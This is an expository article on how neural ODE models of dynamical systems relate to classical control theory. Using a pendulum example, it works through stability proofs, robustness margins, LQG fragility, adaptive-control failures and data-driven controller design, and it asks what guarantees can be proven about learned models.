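# Neural networks and classical control theory: what can be explained and guaranteed about learned dynamical models

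## Dynamical models, feedback and the meaning of a guarantee

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with steering machines and processes, such as holding an aircraft level, keeping a reactor at its set temperature, or moving a robot arm along a path. Many of its methods start from a model, a set of equations that predicts how the machine responds to each command. Engineers traditionally derived those equations from physics or fitted simple ones to measurements, but increasingly they fit neural networks instead. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. With suitable weights, it can approximate behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a compact formula.

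With a simple model, an engineer can often prove that the controlled machine will settle where it should and avoid dangerous conditions, and can identify the term in the equation behind a given behaviour. Both are harder with a more flexible model such as a neural network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of proof to the black-box nature of networks, and also stresses that any stability guarantee holds only under its assumptions.

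### A pendulum and its feedback loop

Picture a rod that pivots at its lower end, with a motor at the pivot. Let θ be its angle from upright, in radians, and T the motor's torque. The rod obeys

θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where the two primes denote acceleration. The 8 is the reciprocal of the rod's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation), and the 2 is the strength of gravity's torque relative to that inertia. The rod, motor and bearing together are the plant, the physical system under control. No real plant follows its equation exactly, since bearings rub and motors have limits, but in the worked examples here the equation counts as the truth and every other model as an approximation to it.

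The angle alone does not determine what happens next. A rod swinging through upright at speed and a rod balancing there have the same θ. Adding the angular velocity ω = θ' removes the ambiguity, so the pair x = (θ, ω) is the state: the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system evolves. The input u is the torque T. In these terms the equation becomes θ' = ω and ω' = 2 sin θ + 8T, or, for any system of this kind,

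x' = f(x, u).

The function f is the vector field. It assigns to each state and input the direction and speed at which the state moves.

With the motor off, the vector field is zero at two positions, upright and hanging straight down. These are equilibria, states at which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. The upright equilibrium is unstable, and a rod released from a tilt of one degree falls past 30 degrees within three seconds.

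A torque schedule fixed in advance cannot prevent the fall, because it takes no account of the actual tilt. Böttcher (2025), in *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks*, calls such inputs open-loop, as opposed to closed-loop inputs that depend on the current state. Feedback is the closed-loop arrangement: sensors measure the state and a control law computes the input from it. One law that works here, leaving aside how an engineer would arrive at it, is T = −½θ − ¼ω. Substituting it into the pendulum equation gives

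θ'' = 2 sin θ − 4θ − 2ω,

which has no free input left. This is the closed loop, plant and controller together, and it is the system whose behaviour matters in operation.

### Three models of the same plant

The physical equation is one model of the pendulum. It has two constants to measure, and it holds at every angle.

Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ, which gives the linear approximation θ'' = 2θ + 8T. At 30 degrees, its gravity term is 1.05 instead of the true 1.00, an error most controllers would handle. At 90 degrees, the term is 3.14 instead of 2. At the hanging position, it is 6.28 instead of zero, so the linear model lacks that equilibrium. Engineers accept these errors because the theory of linear systems is so complete and because a working controller keeps the rod near upright.

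The third model is a neural ODE, a differential equation whose vector field is a neural network:

x' = f(x, u; weights).

Nothing in the learned model corresponds to a sine, a 2 or an 8, but it is fitted in much the same way as a physical equation. Kidger (2021), in *On Neural Differential Equations*, points out that epidemiologists already fit the infection and recovery rates of a standard epidemic model by comparing its trajectories with recorded ones, and that a neural ODE is fitted by the same procedure with a more flexible right-hand side. Kidger traces the idea to the 1990s, including a 1992 network trained to match the dynamics of a chemical reaction.

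The name "neural ODE" has a second use, which causes some confusion. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, set off the current interest by treating the equation as a kind of deep network. A residual network, a common image-recognition design, transforms its data in discrete layers, each adding a correction to the output of the previous one. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations*, describe how such layers amount to crude time steps of a differential equation. Letting the steps shrink to zero gives a network of continuous depth, in which "time" is only progress through the computation. On handwritten digits, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues' version had an error rate of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.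 In control, time is physical time and the equation describes a machine, and "neural ODE" has that sense from here on. Böttcher studies a different arrangement, in which a neural network serves as the controller and chooses the inputs to a system whose dynamics are already known.

### How a neural ODE learns from trajectories

Training starts with recordings: states and inputs of the plant at regular times. A numerical solver starts the model at a recorded state, applies the recorded inputs, and steps the equation forward. The training program then compares the predicted states x̂ₖ with the recorded states xₖ and adds up the squared differences,

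loss = Σₖ |x̂ₖ − xₖ|².

Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The calculation is complicated by the solver, since the weights affect the loss only through it. One can differentiate through every step the solver took. Chen and colleagues instead solve a second differential equation backwards in time, which yields the same information without storing the intermediate steps.

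In *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs*, Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) give a concrete training recipe for a standard model of two competing species with four equilibria and no inputs. They simulated 100 trajectories of 101 states each, used 80 for training and 20 for validation, and cut them into overlapping windows of ten observation intervals. Each window begins at an observed state, so prediction errors have little time to accumulate. The solver took eight steps between consecutive observations.

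One of the four equilibria is unstable, so trajectories move away from it and the recordings contain almost no data nearby. In all ten training runs, the ordinary network had no equilibrium close to that point, though it had the right kind of equilibrium at each of the three that the trajectories did visit. The same problem could affect a model used to balance a pendulum, because a freely moving pendulum leaves the upright position at once.

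Inputs need the same care as states. Suppose an engineer records the pendulum only while the law T = −½θ − ¼ω is running. Then 8T always equals −4θ − 2ω, and the two equations

θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T and θ'' = 2 sin θ − 4θ − 2ω

fit the recordings equally well. In the second equation the motor does nothing at all. No amount of such data can separate the two, and a controller designed on the wrong one would be useless. The usual cure is to vary the input independently of the state. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) draws motor commands at random from the permitted range, holds each for a short while and records the response, expressly so that the effect of the input can be identified. The experiments in *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) likewise drive every trajectory with its own independently sampled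 signal.

### Stability and safety in formulas

Whichever model an engineer uses, the properties to prove are the same. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, give the standard definitions for a closed loop x' = F(x), with the equilibrium shifted to x = 0. The equilibrium is stable if the state stays as close to it as anyone demands, provided it starts close enough: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

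|x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, states that start nearby converge to it.

Checking this definition directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories. A Lyapunov function avoids that. It is an energy-like function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increasing along trajectories:

V' = ∇V(x) · F(x) ≤ 0.

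If V' is strictly negative away from the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For the pendulum under the law above,

V = ½ω² + 2θ² − 2(1 − cos θ)

does the job, and a line of calculus gives V' = −2ω². That is zero whenever the rod is momentarily at rest, so the strict condition fails. But upright is the only place where the closed loop can remain at rest, and a refinement of the theorem known as LaSalle's invariance principle then gives convergence. The proof never solves the equation of motion. It does use every term of it.

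The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium,

{x(0) : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞}.

With unlimited torque, the law above brings the rod back from any starting state. If the motor's torque is capped at T = 0.1, a rod starting at rest at 30 degrees falls, because gravity contributes 2 sin 30° = 1 to the acceleration and the motor can contribute at most 0.8. The torque limit, which the original equation left out, has shrunk the region of attraction.

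Real plants also suffer disturbances. Input-to-state stability is the property that bounded disturbances d produce bounded deviations:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d| so far).

The term β decays to zero over time, and γ grows from zero with the size of the disturbance. For example, a steady push that adds 0.1 to the pendulum's acceleration leaves the controlled rod resting about three degrees off upright. This is perhaps the most important of the definitions for learned models, because Schoellig and colleagues count the model's error as part of the disturbance. A bound on model mismatch, the difference between the model's vector field and the plant's, therefore also limits how far the plant can stray.

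Safety is a separate matter from convergence. A rod at 29 degrees satisfies a 30-degree limit, but if it is moving outward fast enough no permitted torque will stop it in time. What an engineer needs is a forward invariant set S, one that trajectories never leave once inside:

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0.

Lyapunov functions provide such sets, since a quantity that never increases stays at or below its starting value. Every state of the pendulum with V ≤ 0.28 has an angle within 30 degrees of upright. So if the motor has enough torque, a rod that starts upright and turning at 0.7 radians per second will never pass that limit.

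### A class of models, one trained model, or the plant

All of these formulas contain a vector field, and what a guarantee covers depends on which one is used. A theorem may cover every model of a certain form, and a calculation may cover one network with its final weights, but neither by itself establishes a result about the machine. Published claims do not always make clear which of the three they cover.

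Pacifico and colleagues prove that, for any continuous vector field on a closed, bounded region and any finite list of its equilibria, some network of their design approximates the field to within any chosen tolerance and is exactly zero at every listed point. Each listed point is therefore an equilibrium of the network too, though the network may have others. The theorem does not establish how large the network must be for a given field, or guarantee that training will find it. In the case of the missing equilibrium, the ordinary networks could have represented a good model, because they formed a larger family that included the constrained ones, but training did not find one.

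A claim about one trained model is narrower but more concrete. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) examines whether inputs can move the state of a network in several directions after it has been trained on data from an electrical circuit. It presents the results as local properties of the learned dynamics, which is the right scope, because a different training run would need a new analysis and applying the results to the circuit itself would need a further argument.

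A correct proof about a model can fail to hold for the plant. Suppose a learned model of the pendulum overestimates the motor's strength by a factor of two, giving θ'' = 2 sin θ + 16T. Under the gentle law T = −0.2θ − 0.2ω, the model near upright becomes θ'' = −1.2θ − 3.2ω, which is stable, and one can prove this with a Lyapunov function. Under the same law, the plant near upright becomes θ'' = 0.4θ − 1.6ω, which is unstable, so the rod falls over.

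Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, found this failure in every case they tried with a popular method. The method trains a network to translate the state into a longer list of numbers whose evolution is nearly linear, then designs a linear controller for that list. On four simulated plants that are unstable without control, all 40 controllers stabilised their models but left the plant locally unstable. For a double pendulum on a cart, the model predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, while the simulated plant fell. The model computes each step from its own last prediction, whereas in operation the network has to translate each new state the plant produces. Abuduweili and Liu prove that stability carries over if the model and the true closed loop have the same linear approximation at the target. When they also trained the model to match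 a locally fitted linear model, all 40 new controllers stabilised the plant. These tests were all in simulation, and hardware would add some further mismatch.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that finite data cannot close the gap without further assumptions. The proof considers a planned sequence of inputs that takes the system through a state with no recorded data nearby. It then constructs two hypothetical plants by adding a smooth bump to the vector field at that state, upward for one plant and downward for the other. Both plants agree with every recording, but their trajectories separate, and the bump can be arbitrarily tall. Any method that is sound for all plants consistent with the data must therefore either decline to answer or return a reachable set (all the states the system might reach) of unlimited width. For example, recordings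 of the pendulum within 20 degrees of upright are consistent with a cable that snags at 40 degrees.

A guarantee that holds between recorded points requires an assumption about the mismatch between the model and the system there, such as a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the mismatch can change from one state to the next. Huang and colleagues note that data can refute such a bound but never establish it away from the samples. The bound has to come from another source, such as known physics with parameters in known ranges.

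Given a bound on the mismatch, a model's certificate does say something about the plant, at a cost. Suppose a function φ is positive on the safe states, and the controller makes φ' ≥ −αφ on the model for some α > 0. If the mismatch is at most γ and the slope of φ at most L, then on the plant φ' ≥ −αφ − Lγ. The plant may now leave the set φ ≥ 0, but it cannot leave the slightly larger set

φ ≥ −Lγ/α,

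because at that edge φ can no longer decrease. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) restates this known margin and shows that models which discard part of the state incur an additional one. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) goes further and requires three separate guarantees before deployment: that training has converged, that the controller tolerates the mismatch, and that a condition checked at sampled states holds between them too.

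### Three senses of "interpretable"

Explanation needs similar care, because people ask for at least three different things under the name of interpretability.

Users of a model sometimes want its parameters to have physical meaning. A technician who fits a heavier rod to a pendulum knows which constants in its equation will change. No single weight in a neural ODE has this kind of meaning. Mixed models add a network to a physical equation, but Kidger warns that the physical constants may then lose their usual meaning. In θ'' = a sin θ + bT + network(θ, ω), the network can absorb part of gravity's effect, so that the fitted value of a no longer measures anything in particular. Kidger suggests either fitting the physical part first and training the network only on what remains, or penalising the network for being large.

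Others want a map of the model's behaviour that shows where its equilibria lie, which of them are stable, and which starting states lead where. A neural ODE with two or three state variables can meet this standard even though its weights are opaque. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) builds the network so that its equilibria can be read off directly. After training on trajectories up to time 0.25, the model followed the true system closely up to time 100 and correctly located the input values at which several steady states coexist. Knowing the physical meaning of every constant in an equation does not replace such a map, since even a pendulum under periodic forcing can move chaotically. The map also describes only the model, which can differ from the plant. For Pacifico and colleagues' ordinary network, it would have shown no equilibrium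 where the true system has one.

An accident investigator typically wants to know the reason for a single decision. Under the law T = −½θ − ¼ω, a torque of −0.3 at θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.4 can be explained completely, with −0.2 coming from the angle and −0.1 from the velocity. If the controller instead searches over thousands of futures predicted by a neural ODE, the explanation has to include those predictions and any errors in them. Sivaranjani and colleagues observe that when a design based on such a model performs badly, the root cause is often unclear, and the engineer has to resort to trial and error.

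## What classical control theory proves and what it assumes

The pendulum's balancing law T = −½θ − ¼ω appeared earlier without a derivation. Engineers can derive such laws with almost routine classical methods if they first replace the pendulum equation with its linear approximation near upright, θ'' = 2θ + 8T.

### A controller for the pendulum

Take a law of the form T = −k₁θ − k₂ω, with two gains still to choose. Substituting it into the linear model gives

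θ'' + 8k₂θ' + (8k₁ − 2)θ = 0.

The behaviour of the solutions depends on the roots of the characteristic polynomial s² + 8k₂s + (8k₁ − 2), because each root s contributes a term that grows or decays like eˢᵗ. Engineers call these roots poles. If every pole has a negative real part, every solution dies out. Putting both poles at −2 requires the polynomial

s² + 4s + 4 = (s + 2)²,

which fixes k₁ = 0.75 and k₂ = 0.5. Under the resulting law, T = −0.75θ − 0.5ω, a rod released from a small tilt has less than 2% of that tilt left after three seconds.

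Finding a Lyapunov function is equally mechanical. Write the closed loop as x' = Ax, where A is a matrix, and try V = xᵀPx for some symmetric matrix P. Requiring V' = −(θ² + ω²) turns the search into the linear equation AᵀP + PA = −I, whose solution here is the matrix with rows (9/8, 1/8) and (1/8, 5/32). Written out,

V = (9/8)θ² + (1/4)θω + (5/32)ω²,

which is positive everywhere except upright. For a linear system this recipe cannot miss. The equation has a positive solution exactly when the loop is asymptotically stable, whereas for a nonlinear system a failed search for V may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

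Now suppose the motor is not what the model assumed. Let its true strength be μ times the modelled one, so that the plant near upright obeys θ'' = 2θ + 8μT. The characteristic polynomial becomes

s² + 4μs + (6μ − 2).

A quadratic of this form has both roots in the stable half of the plane exactly when both lower coefficients are positive, so the loop is stable exactly when μ > 1/3. At μ = 1/3, the proportional part of the torque just cancels gravity. A motor at 40% of its modelled strength still balances the rod. If the sign of μ is wrong, the loop is unstable at any motor strength, because 6μ − 2 is negative for every negative μ.

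The linear model puts no upper limit on μ because it leaves out the delay between measuring the angle and applying the torque, which every real loop has. With the motor as modelled, the loop tolerates a delay of up to 0.32 seconds. With a motor ten times as strong, it tolerates only 0.04 seconds.

### What linearity buys

The sum of two trajectories of a linear system is also a trajectory. Because of this superposition property, a finite matrix calculation can settle questions about infinitely many trajectories.

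One such question is controllability: can the inputs take the state from any value to any other? For x' = Ax + Bu with n state variables, the answer is yes exactly when the matrix

[B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n. For the pendulum, B = (0, 8) and AB = (8, 0), which point in different directions, so the test succeeds. It fails for two identical pendulums whose motors receive the same command. The difference between their angles obeys δ'' = 2δ, with no input in it, and no controller can keep both rods up for long.

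Observability is the corresponding question of whether the sensor measurements, together with the known inputs, determine the state. Measuring only the pendulum's angle is enough, since the velocity is the angle's rate of change. Near upright, measuring only the velocity is also enough, because the acceleration due to gravity depends on the tilt. If the rod swung in a horizontal plane, gravity would not affect its motion, and velocity measurements could not determine the angle. For nonlinear systems, including neural ODEs, applying the same tests to a linear approximation gives only local answers.

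Linearity also makes optimal control solvable. Linear-quadratic control looks for the inputs that minimise a total of squared deviations and squared effort,

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

where the matrices Q and R set the relative importance of each. The answer is always a fixed feedback law u = −Kx, and one matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives K. The pendulum law above happens to be optimal in this sense. It minimises the integral of 3θ² + ω² + 16T² on the linear model.

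The optimality of a linear-quadratic regulator guarantees stability margins that the designer did not have to specify. If sensors measure the whole state and the controller acts continuously, the system stays stable when the motor's strength is anything above half its modelled value. It also tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag, a measure of how late the response to a sinusoidal command arrives. Regulators that act only at sampling instants lose these fixed margins, though fast sampling nearly restores them. The pendulum stays stable down to one third of the modelled motor strength, so it tolerates a larger drop than the general guarantee covers.

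### Proofs that cover a set of plants

Robust control starts from the admission that the model is wrong and proves stability for every plant within a stated distance of it. Its basic tool is the small-gain theorem. Define the gain of a stable system as the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal, with the signal's size measured as the square root of its integrated square. If the nominal closed loop M and the model error Δ feed signals to each other, the combination is stable whenever

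gain(M) × gain(Δ) < 1.

Any signal that travels once around the loop then comes back smaller.

For the pendulum, let the actual torque be the commanded torque plus an error equal to δ times the commanded torque. The error acts through the part of the loop M = (4s + 6)/(s + 2)², whose largest gain is 1.5, at zero frequency. Stability therefore holds for any δ with gain below 2/3. If δ is constant, this covers values of μ from 1/3 to 5/3. The lower limit is exact, but the upper one is stricter than necessary, since the direct calculation gave no upper limit. Unlike the polynomial calculation, the same proof also covers a motor whose strength drifts over time or whose response depends on frequency.

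The theorem can also extend a proof from the linear model to the nonlinear pendulum. The linear model overstates gravity's effect by 2(θ − sin θ), which is never more than 2.44 times the size of θ. The closed loop turns an unwanted acceleration into an angle with a gain of at most 1/4. The product of the two is 0.61, which is below 1, so with unlimited torque the control law brings the full pendulum back from any starting state. A controller designed on the simple model is therefore proven to work on the more accurate one, but the proof needs a bound on the difference between the two models at every angle.

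### Fitting a linear model, with error bars

The coefficients 2 and 8 have so far come from physics. To learn them from data, the engineer samples the plant at regular times and fits

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ,

where w is random noise. Least squares chooses the A and B that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. As Schoellig and colleagues set out, the solution is a closed formula, and statistical theory surrounds the estimate with a region, often an ellipsoid, that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability. The region is wide in directions that the recorded states and inputs hardly explored.

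Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, connected such a region to a guarantee on the controller. Their procedure estimates the model, bounds its error, and then designs a controller that stabilises every plant within the bound. The theory assumes N separate experiments that start from rest with random inputs, and uses only the last transition of each. With n state variables and p inputs, the error in B is at most

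16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ_w and σ_u are the sizes of the noise and the inputs. The excess of the controller's cost over the optimum shrinks at the same rate, as 1/√N, once N is large enough.

Suppose the engineer samples the pendulum every tenth of a second, so that the motor's coefficient in B is about 0.8, and the noise is a tenth the size of the input. After 10,000 experiments, the theorem's 95% confidence bound on the error is 0.08, about a tenth of the coefficient, while the typical error would be nearer 0.001. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that even optimal analyses often miss the constants seen in practice, and suggest the bootstrap as an alternative. It simulates the fitted model many times, fits a new model to each simulated data set and takes the spread of the results as the error estimate. They still recommend the theoretical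 bounds for mission-critical systems, where an empirical check is not enough.

The bounds matter because a controller that ignores the estimation error can fail to stabilise the plant. Dean and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable plant with three state variables, and controllers designed as if the estimates were exact frequently failed to stabilise it, even with abundant data. The robust design produced a stabilising controller from few observations. Their bound also contains a trade-off, since heavily damped plants are easy to control but hard to estimate because inputs barely move them, while unstable plants are easy to estimate but hard to control. Schoellig and colleagues add that for certain linear systems the amount of data needed can grow exponentially in the worst case.

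The results above separate learning from operation. A controller that learns while it runs faces the ambiguity described earlier for data recorded under one fixed control law. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, show when this ambiguity is harmless. For a plant with a single state variable, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ, data recorded under u = Kx determine only the sum a + bK. If the cost includes a penalty on the input, this sum does not determine the best K. Without that penalty, the best K is −a/b, and an error that scales a and b by the same factor leaves K correct.

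The difference affects the regret, the total extra cost compared with an optimal controller that knew the plant. Vignola and colleagues prove that the expected regret over T steps grows no faster than log² T when data from the optimal law are enough to determine that law. Near a plant where those data are not enough, no method can guarantee growth slower than √T. Ignoring constants, these rates give about 190 and 1,000 over a million steps.

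The guarantee requires an initial gain that already stabilises the unknown plant, and rough bounds on the plant's coefficients. The algorithm returns permanently to the initial gain if the state grows too large or the estimates look unusable. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, since the cost of a single run varies by about √T even under the optimal controller.

### Controllers straight from recordings

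A linear system's possible trajectories can be described directly from recorded data, without a model. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) proves this for a single recording of a controllable linear system, in a theorem now known as Willems' fundamental lemma. By superposition, any weighted sum of overlapping windows of L samples from the recording is a possible trajectory. The theorem adds that, if the input was varied enough, every trajectory of length L that the system can produce is such a sum.

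The exact condition for a "varied enough" input is persistent excitation. Windows of L consecutive input samples, each shifted by one sample from the last, form the columns of a matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order L if no row of this matrix is a linear combination of the others. A constant torque has order one and a sinusoid has order two, however long the recording, while a random signal reaches any order given enough samples. The lemma requires order L + n, where n is the number of state variables. Willems and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that the required order exceeds the window length.

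Little data is needed if the measurements are perfect. By their formula, nine samples of torque and angle are enough to determine the linear pendulum's laws completely.

Engineers can use the recording to design a controller directly. Collect the recorded states in a matrix X, the same states one step later in X⁺, and the inputs in U. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, if the stacked rows of U and X are independent, one searches for a matrix Θ that makes P = XΘ symmetric and positive and the block matrix with rows (P, X⁺Θ) and ((X⁺Θ)ᵀ, P) positive as well. This is a convex problem that standard software solves. The feedback gain is

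K = UΘP⁻¹.

The method works because X⁺ = AX + BU, so X⁺Θ equals (A + BK)P even when A and B are unknown. The positivity condition is then exactly the condition for a Lyapunov function of the closed loop. The same recorded windows can also replace the model in predictive control, where the controller repeatedly optimises a sequence of future inputs and applies only the first.

If the plant is linear and the measurements are exact, this is a guarantee about the plant itself, with no model in between. For any other plant, linearity is a modelling assumption, and its error needs a bound, as before. Noise breaks the exact version, so practical variants add error terms to the equations and penalties to the optimisation, or design a controller for every plant consistent with a noise bound.

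Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021) later weakened both the controllability and the excitation requirements in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*. *Data-Driven Tests for Controllability* derives a way to check from the recording itself whether the system is controllable. Weaker excitation can be enough for a particular plant and task. But Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) prove in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that only persistently exciting inputs are guaranteed to work on every controllable system, so an engineer who does not yet know the plant needs such an input to have that guarantee.

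### Optimal and fragile

Linear-quadratic control guarantees generous stability margins only if sensors measure every state variable. Usually they do not, so engineers typically estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with each measurement. Feeding these estimates into the linear-quadratic law gives LQG, the optimal controller for a linear plant with Gaussian noise, but LQG does not guarantee the same margins.

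Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the matter with an abstract of three words: "There are none." The counterexample is a plant with two state variables, one input and one measurement,

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂' = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + noise.

Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and σ the strength of the disturbance w, and let the true input gain be m times the modelled one. The loop becomes unstable as soon as m exceeds

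1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q = σ = 1, the closed loop is stable only for m between about 0.92 and 1.06. With q = σ = 1,000, it becomes unstable if m exceeds 1 by just 0.1%. If sensors measured both state variables, the loop with the same feedback gain at q = 1 would be stable for any m above 0.47.

The problem comes from the filter, which uses the modelled gain to predict the effect of each command. When the true gain differs, the filter's estimates are wrong in a way that the optimisation does not account for. Doyle points out that the margins shrink when designers penalise control effort less or assume stronger disturbances, which were common ways to make a design less sensitive. The problem also affects stable plants.

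The example shows that an LQG controller's optimality on the model guarantees no tolerance of model error, but not that every such controller is fragile, so designers have to check each case. As a repair, Doyle suggests designing the filter as though extra noise entered the plant. In the example with q = 1, assuming that noise of intensity one million enters alongside the input widens the tolerated range to roughly 0.52 to 6, but the filter is then no longer optimal for the actual noise.

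### Adaptation and the dynamics left out

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains during operation to handle uncertainty about the plant. Around 1980, theorists proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper bound on the number of the plant's poles and its exact relative degree. Relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, and it governs how sluggishly the output follows a fast input.

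In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) studied what happens when those assumptions fail, as they do on any physical machine. Their simulated plant behaves at low frequencies like y' = −y + 2u, the model the design uses, but it also has two fast, well-damped modes that the design ignores. Under the feedback u = −κy, the model is stable for every positive κ, but the full plant is stable only for κ up to about 17.

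In one of their experiments, the controller should hold the output at zero while a constant disturbance of 3 adds to the output. The adaptation rule raises κ at a rate equal to the square of the measured output and never lowers it. Feedback shrinks the measured output to 3/(1 + 2κ) but never to zero, so κ keeps rising and passes 17 after roughly 800 seconds. In the simulation, the output seemed settled for a long time before the loop went unstable. A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure, and halving the disturbance quadruples the time it takes.

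A sinusoidal disturbance caused the same drift at every frequency tested. A sinusoidal command could do damage faster. At 16.1 radians per second, where the neglected modes delay the response by half a cycle, the loop became unstable within a 20-second simulation. A slightly larger sinusoid at 8 radians per second did no harm.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues' 1983 report under the same title concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. The published paper limits this conclusion to the algorithms as presented in the cited literature, and recommends them only with a "safety net", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

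In a commentary printed alongside Rohrs and colleagues' paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström argued that the underlying fault was poor excitation. A constant command can determine only one parameter, so two adjustable gains can drift along a curve of values that fit the data equally well, until the neglected modes destabilise the system. A strong enough command at a suitably low frequency removes the drift. Where nobody can choose the command, the controller should monitor excitation and stop adapting when it is too low, which Åström summarises as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had granted that excitation helps, but warned that it may protect against only an extremely small amount of modelling error. Their positions were close, and in the same year Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) wrote a joint report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*.

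### The reply from robust control

Both failures occurred because the designs treated the model as exact. Robust control accounts for model error in the design, usually by assuming a limit on its size at each frequency. The limit is small at low frequencies, where models are accurate, and larger at high frequencies. The small-gain condition must then hold at every frequency.

The small-gain condition works well on the plant of Rohrs and colleagues. The relative error of the first-order model is negligible for slow signals and reaches about 116% near 20 radians per second. At the controller's initial gain of κ = 0.65, the product in the condition never exceeds 0.15, so a fixed controller with that gain would have been safe by a wide margin. The condition holds for fixed gains up to about 17, which is almost exactly the true limit.

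Confining the adaptive gains to a preset range needs its own stability proof, because a gain that keeps changing can destabilise a loop even if every fixed value in the range is safe. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives such a proof for linear plants whose states are all measured, using an update rule that stops the parameters at a boundary. For the output-feedback setting of Doyle's example, *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) combines identification from finite data with a controller design that allows for the identification error, and it covers unstable plants.

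Robustness to modelling errors requires a more cautious design, and protection against one error can reduce protection against another. Multiplying both of the pendulum controller's gains by ten would let it tolerate a motor with one thirtieth of its modelled strength, but would cut the delay it can tolerate from 0.32 to 0.04 seconds. No choice of gains tolerates every error of up to 100% in the motor's strength, because that range includes a motor that produces no torque.

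Describing the model's error too loosely makes the controller more cautious than it needs to be. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common method for predictive control that lumps all coefficient errors into one bounded disturbance and tightens the constraints to leave room for it. If the pendulum's motor strength is uncertain by 25% and its torque can reach 0.25, the lumped disturbance is an acceleration of up to 0.5 in either direction, as much as gravity causes at a tilt of 14 degrees. The controller has to allow for this disturbance at all times, even though the actual error is zero when the motor is idle.

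Dean and colleagues say that methods using more precise descriptions of the error are much less conservative than the small-gain approach. These methods are computationally intractable in general, though good heuristics are available. Schoellig and colleagues report that worst-case regions for learned models are often hard to obtain or too conservative to use, so practitioners sample a limited number of scenarios instead.

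Both kinds of caution assume a nominal model and a credible limit on its error. Böttcher quotes Alexey Ivakhnenko, a pioneer of deep learning, who objected in 1971 that control theory based on differential equations is inadequate for complex systems because identifying their input-output paths is impractical. A neural ODE is one way to obtain the differential equation from data, but it does not provide a limit on the error, which is needed to check the small-gain condition.

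## What theorems allow and rule out for neural ODEs

Theorems can convert one bound on a neural ODE's error into another, such as a bound on the error in the vector field into a bound on the error in predicted trajectories. They also show which bounds cannot be obtained with any amount of data or computing. Most of these theorems assume a finite Lipschitz constant, which nearly every network has.

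### One trajectory through each state

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs differ by at most L times the distance between its inputs. Common activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside each layer), such as tanh and ReLU (max(0, z)), never have a slope above 1. The weights are finite, so the whole network has a finite L, which is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices.

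Hintermüller, Hinze and Korolev (2026), in *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs*, prove that a neural ODE with a Lipschitz activation function has exactly one solution from every starting state, even if its weights jump over time. The proof rewrites the equation as

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

and uses the right-hand side to improve guesses. Insert any guess for the trajectory, and the integral returns another. In a suitably weighted distance, each round shrinks the gap between two guesses to at most 1 − e^(−LT) of its previous size, where T is the time horizon. Repeating the step therefore leads every guess to the same trajectory.

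Some differential equations have solutions that become infinite in finite time, or several solutions from the same starting state. Starting from x = 1 at t = 0, the solution of x' = x² reaches infinity at t = 1. Starting from x = 0, the solution of x' = √|x| can stay at zero for any length of time and then leave. A Lipschitz network rules out both problems, but it also rules out some real behaviour. Dry friction brings a swinging rod to a complete stop in finite time, so rods with different histories can end up in the same state. Trajectories of a Lipschitz neural ODE can approach each other but never merge, so the model can only approximate the stop by slowing down very sharply.

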